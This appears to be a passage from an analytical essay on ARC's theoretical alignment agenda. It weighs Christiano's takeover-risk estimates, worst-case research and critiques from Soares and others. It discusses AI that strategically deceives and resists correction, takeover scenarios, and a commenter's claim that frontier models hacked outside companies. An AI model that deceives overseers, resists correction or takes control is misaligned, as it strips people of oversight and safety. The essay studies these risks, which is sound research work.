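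If poor implementation caused 15 of the 20 takeovers, broken methods would cause only five, and success would have to prevent four of them. If starting now added only five points, success would have to prevent eight takeovers, so ARC's tools would also have to help developers who used workable methods badly. They might, since an accurate estimate of a model's risk would also help a careless developer who acted on it.

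The table starts from the version with 12 takeovers and assumes that success would prevent a third of them. It keeps the chance of a takeover after a breakdown at one half.

| Chance that existing methods break down | Chance of success that ARC's work adds | Cut in takeover risk |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 10% | 0.40 points |
| 20% | 10% | 0.33 points |
| 30% | 10% | 0.50 points |
| 10% | 10% | 0.17 points |
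| 24% | 5% | 0.20 points |
| 24% | 1% | 0.04 points |

The formula multiplies these inputs, so halving any one halves the result. ARC's chance of success matters most in practice because people disagree about it the most. Matolcsi put it at roughly zero for the full plan, while his former colleagues usually said 10–20%. Someone twice as optimistic as Christiano about existing methods would still see a fair amount of value in ARC's work, but someone who gave ARC a one-in-a-thousand chance would see almost none, however worried they were about AI.

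Christiano also thought that if ARC was going to fail, there was a significant probability that it would find out within 6–12 months. Suppose "significant" means half. ARC would then have a 45% chance of discovering within a year that the plan doesn't work. If it didn't, its chance of success would rise from 10% to 10/55, or about 18%. The gamble would therefore take fewer resources on average, because ARC could often stop early.

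### In what sense Christiano is an optimist

In the comments on his post, Christiano wrote that it was fairly likely that existing methods could scale in principle but that a takeover would happen anyway because of poor implementation. He thought developers could push these methods much harder, and called this one of the main arguments against working on a project like ARC.

A commenter asked Christiano how this fitted with his overall estimate of takeover risk, also about 20–30%. He replied that a breakdown would not necessarily lead to a takeover, because people might find new methods or agree not to build AI they could not control. His numbers are consistent if many breakdowns end without a takeover, but then "fairly likely" can't mean more than about 30%.

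Christiano's estimate of the overall danger has not obviously changed much since 2021. He told Filan that year that misalignment made the future 10–20% worse in expectation, a figure that already allowed for the chance of success. If alignment failed as badly as possible, he thought the loss would be close to 100%. These figures measure lost value, so they aren't directly comparable with the chance of a takeover. He has become more worried about how soon a takeover could happen. In September 2026 he wrote that there was a meaningful risk of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", and that the AI industry was not on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level.

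His November remark to Patel, that no single current approach has better than even odds of controlling superintelligence, is harder to reconcile with the 20–30% figure. Two approaches with a 45% chance each would give a 70% chance that at least one worked if their failures were independent, but Christiano thinks the failures are correlated, which lowers that chance. He may expect the approaches to work better in combination, or he may consider superintelligence harder to control than the "broadly superhuman" AI in his earlier estimate. He may also have become more pessimistic since the summer.

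Theory was never the main source of Christiano's optimism. In the discussion of *My research methodology* (2021), he compared his views with a more pessimistic critic's. He thought his greater hope for new alignment technology might account for a 25–50% reduction in risk. More of their disagreement came from his belief that "winging it" could work long enough for early AI systems to change the situation completely.

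### Why assume the worst?

Christiano gave the general case for worst-case research in that 2021 essay. He wanted to prevent "egregious misalignment", in which an AI strategically deceives people and resists correction. Whether most proposed methods work depends on what neural networks learn and how they change as developers scale them up. He hoped to find an algorithm that would work in every case while remaining competitive with unsafe alternatives.

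He thought the higher standard could make research easier in some ways. Thinking of one story in which an algorithm fails is often quicker than measuring how it behaves in practice. Researchers can use simple, extreme examples, and their results may still apply if AI develops in an unexpected direction. He estimated a 25–50% chance of finding a strategy for which nobody could tell a plausible failure story.

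The stories can be strange, but researchers can still find mistakes in them. Christiano imagined an AI that predicts camera footage by simulating atoms and reads the footage directly from the simulation, without learning how atoms relate to the things people care about. He then noticed this was impossible, because the AI's computer would have to simulate itself in full detail. He changed the story so that the AI used simpler but alien concepts, and the original problem returned.

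Buck Shlegeris's *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021) distinguishes several reasons for assuming the worst. One is that an opponent may be looking for your mistakes. If ten people check an unaligned AI's plans, the AI will probably find a harmful plan that all ten miss, so blocking most of its options achieves little.

But gradient descent isn't an opponent in this sense, because it doesn't try to produce dangerous models. If half the models it might find were safe, developers would have an even chance of getting a safe one. ARC's counterexamples show that training could produce a human simulator, but not how likely that is, which developers also need to know.

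ARC's approach is closer to that of cryptographers, who assume that an eavesdropper reads every message. They know this is usually false, but a method that works under that assumption also works when nobody is listening. If they can't find such a method, they learn that people must keep eavesdroppers out in some other way.

Shlegeris also gave a reason that applies particularly to optimists. Suppose the chance of success follows a logistic curve:

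p = 1 / (1 + e^−(progress − difficulty))

A small amount of extra progress raises the chance of success, p, in proportion to p(1 − p). This is 0.25 when p is 50% and 0.0099 when p is 1% or 99%, so the same progress is about 25 times as valuable at 50% as at either extreme. Someone who expects success should therefore prepare for situations that are worse than expected, and someone who expects disaster should prepare for better ones. Shlegeris wrote that many prominent alignment researchers put the chance of disaster well below 50% and often focus on bad scenarios for roughly this reason.

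He credited Mary Phuong with distinguishing when to believe things will go badly from when to work on cases where they do. Christiano's position in 2026 makes sense given this distinction, because he can think preparing for a breakdown is valuable without thinking one is likely. The curve is only a simple model, and it treats progress as equally easy in every scenario. New methods may be very hard to find in a scenario bad enough to defeat existing ones.

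### Real models may be easier to align

Real neural networks are much messier than the simulators and tidy reasoners in Christiano's stories, and their structure might help with alignment. His 2021 essay and the ELK report both answered that capable networks would probably reason like those in the stories at least some of the time. Christiano added that he knew of no alignment method that worked because a model was complex. A larger, messier network is more likely to contain some neurons that people can understand, but less likely to be understandable throughout.

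That is a good reason to distrust a method that fails on simple examples, but experiments have found helpful structure that ARC's stories gave no reason to expect. In EleutherAI's quirky models, probes on the middle layers usually recovered the correct answer even when the model gave a wrong one. A worst-case researcher would reject those probes because they might fail on another model, but a developer who had to deploy a model next month would probably use them.

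Christiano wanted theoretical and practical work to proceed in parallel. In *My research methodology*, he gave roughly a 50% chance that no big theoretical insight was coming and that only empirical work would matter. Even if theorists found a very good algorithm, he expected practical work to eventually exceed theoretical work by orders of magnitude.

One reader, Wei Dai, questioned the essay's comparison with cryptography. Attackers have broken systems that came with security proofs, and Dai asked why this had not made Christiano more pessimistic. Christiano replied that a proof rules out only certain attacks, and that theorists can usually describe the ones it leaves out. He would want many other checks before anyone relied on an alignment algorithm, such as giving it hostile inputs and deliberately choosing bad training conditions.

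### Existing methods may already be failing

A commenter on *Returning to ARC* objected that methods cannot "scale" to superhuman AI if they fail to align today's models. Christiano agreed that these models are not aligned with human intent. But his 20–30% figure referred to methods that could no longer prevent a takeover, and he didn't think existing systems would take over.

The commenter was not satisfied, and argued that what companies call alignment is mostly more reinforcement learning and hand-adjusted rewards. They said frontier models had hacked several outside companies, developers had taken weeks to notice, and such incidents were about equally common however much a company had invested in alignment. Christiano counted adjustments to rewards and training as existing techniques and thought they were more likely to help than the commenter did, but neither tried to settle the disagreement.

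In November 2025, Hubinger had judged existing models much more favorably. He thought it would be a close call between trusting the values Claude 3 Opus would reach after ideal reflection and trusting those a typical person would reach. But he was judging a model's values, while the commenter was judging what companies' methods had prevented.

If the commenter is right, Christiano's 20–30% is too low. A higher figure would strengthen the case for a backup plan, since the plan would be more likely to matter. It would also make it more valuable to improve existing methods now, and that work competes with ARC for the same researchers.

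### Explaining a model does not settle what people want from it

Another commenter argued that no explanation of a model's computation could establish whether the model was aligned. If an employee departs from an instruction, whether this serves the manager depends on why the manager gave it, what the manager misunderstood and whom the decision affects. None of that is inside the employee's head, and much of what makes an AI's action good or bad is similarly outside its weights.

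Christiano responded by starting with simpler questions. ARC is now trying to explain purely computational behaviour, which it can define precisely, and plans to move on to observable events. He thought the philosophical difficulty came from referring to hidden facts, such as whether a diamond is really there. He had some ideas about this but called them "far from a complete story".

He used a chess program to show what an explanation could do without defining a model's goals. The estimate of the program's chance of winning would be lower in games where it wasn't trying to win, even though the explanation would never state that it wasn't trying, because a good explanation must include how trying affects the result. Developers could similarly estimate the chance that something would look horribly wrong if they investigated an incident. That estimate should rise sharply if the model began a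 takeover, unless the takeover would also deceive the investigators.

This is a reasonable answer for disasters that people would recognise, but the employee's case remains difficult. The commenter accepted that explanations could give strong assurance about narrower questions, such as whether a system had used data it should not have. Someone else pointed out that a compact explanation of how an AI does something might help developers build more efficient AI. Christiano did not say whether his estimate of ARC's benefits accounted for that drawback.

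### The agent-foundations critique

Nate Soares thinks ARC's original plan missed the hard part of alignment. In a July 2022 essay on the field's research plans, he proposed a test that needs no theory of human values: building a highly capable AI that reliably turns as much of the universe as possible into diamonds. He thought nobody had any real idea how to do this, and that making an AI truthful would be harder still, because what counts as truthful depends on what people understand and which omissions mislead them.

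He expected a sudden leap in abilities to come from outside gradient descent, and compared it to the way human knowledge grew through culture instead of genes. He accused ELK of "assuming its way out from under the hard problem". He warned that he was arguing with imaginary versions of other researchers in his essay and might misrepresent them.

Soares had more hope for research into what minds and concepts are, including some by people MIRI supported, such as Vanessa Kosoy and Scott Garrabrant. But he expected it to take a century at the pace of the previous decade. He called the alignment problem "normally hard" and was pessimistic mainly because so few people were working on the part he considered central.

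ARC's current agenda addresses some of this. Soares said he would count very ambitious interpretability as a real attempt if it aimed at how abilities generalise, and ARC now wants to explain everything a network has learned and predict how it will behave in new conditions. But ARC plans to build that explanation by watching training, so it would soon be out of date if the model kept learning after deployment. A commenter raised the same problem in 2026, asking whether the agenda would work for AI that learns continuously.

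Christiano expects fewer surprises. He thinks his 2016 description of prosaic AI still fits the systems of 2026, and that the changes between now and broadly superhuman AI will be no larger than those of the past ten years. He also expects that AI could accelerate AI research very rapidly, but some of that acceleration would come from better training methods, and ARC could in principle follow a faster training process.

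ARC can test proposals only against failures somebody has thought of, and the critique also makes this limit more worrying. If the hardest part of alignment is something nobody can yet describe clearly, a proposal can pass these tests for years without addressing it.

### Why not wait for AI to do the mathematics?

AI can now solve mathematical problems that people failed to solve for generations. Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, as Snider recounts, and an OpenAI model has disproved one of ARC's own conjectures. A funder might reasonably decide not to pay theorists for years of work that a machine could soon do in days. Christiano partly shares the hope that AI will do this work. According to Patel, he hopes AI systems will work out how to align superintelligence during an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI rapidly improves itself.

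But a machine can't prove a conjecture until somebody has stated it, and ARC still has no formal definition of "mechanistic". A proof checker can confirm that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but people would still have to judge whether the theorem would help developers control a dangerous model. Christiano expects human attention to be scarce when the matter becomes urgent.

There may also be little time between AI that can do this research well and AI that nobody can control. In September, Christiano thought the full automation of AI research could take anywhere from several months to several years. Even very capable AI would face delays, because some steps have to wait for the results of others. If ARC waited for AI that could do the research, it might have to give that AI a vague problem with little time left to solve it.

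Automation weakens one part of Christiano's estimate, that working now significantly raises ARC's chance of success. If future AI could reproduce all of ARC's theorems in a week, proving them in 2026 would add little. Good definitions, test problems and clear reports of what failed would keep more of their value, because the AI would need them to begin. This is a reason to start now, but to focus more on choosing problems and building tools for automated research than on writing long proofs by hand.

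Better AI mathematicians should also make ARC's approach easier to judge. Christiano said that explaining the tiny AlgoZoo models would be "a huge milestone", and he allowed 6–12 months for signs of failure, a period that ends in the summer of 2027. If researchers using these AI mathematicians still can't explain a network with 432 parameters by then, a lack of skilled labour will no longer be a convincing reason for the failure.
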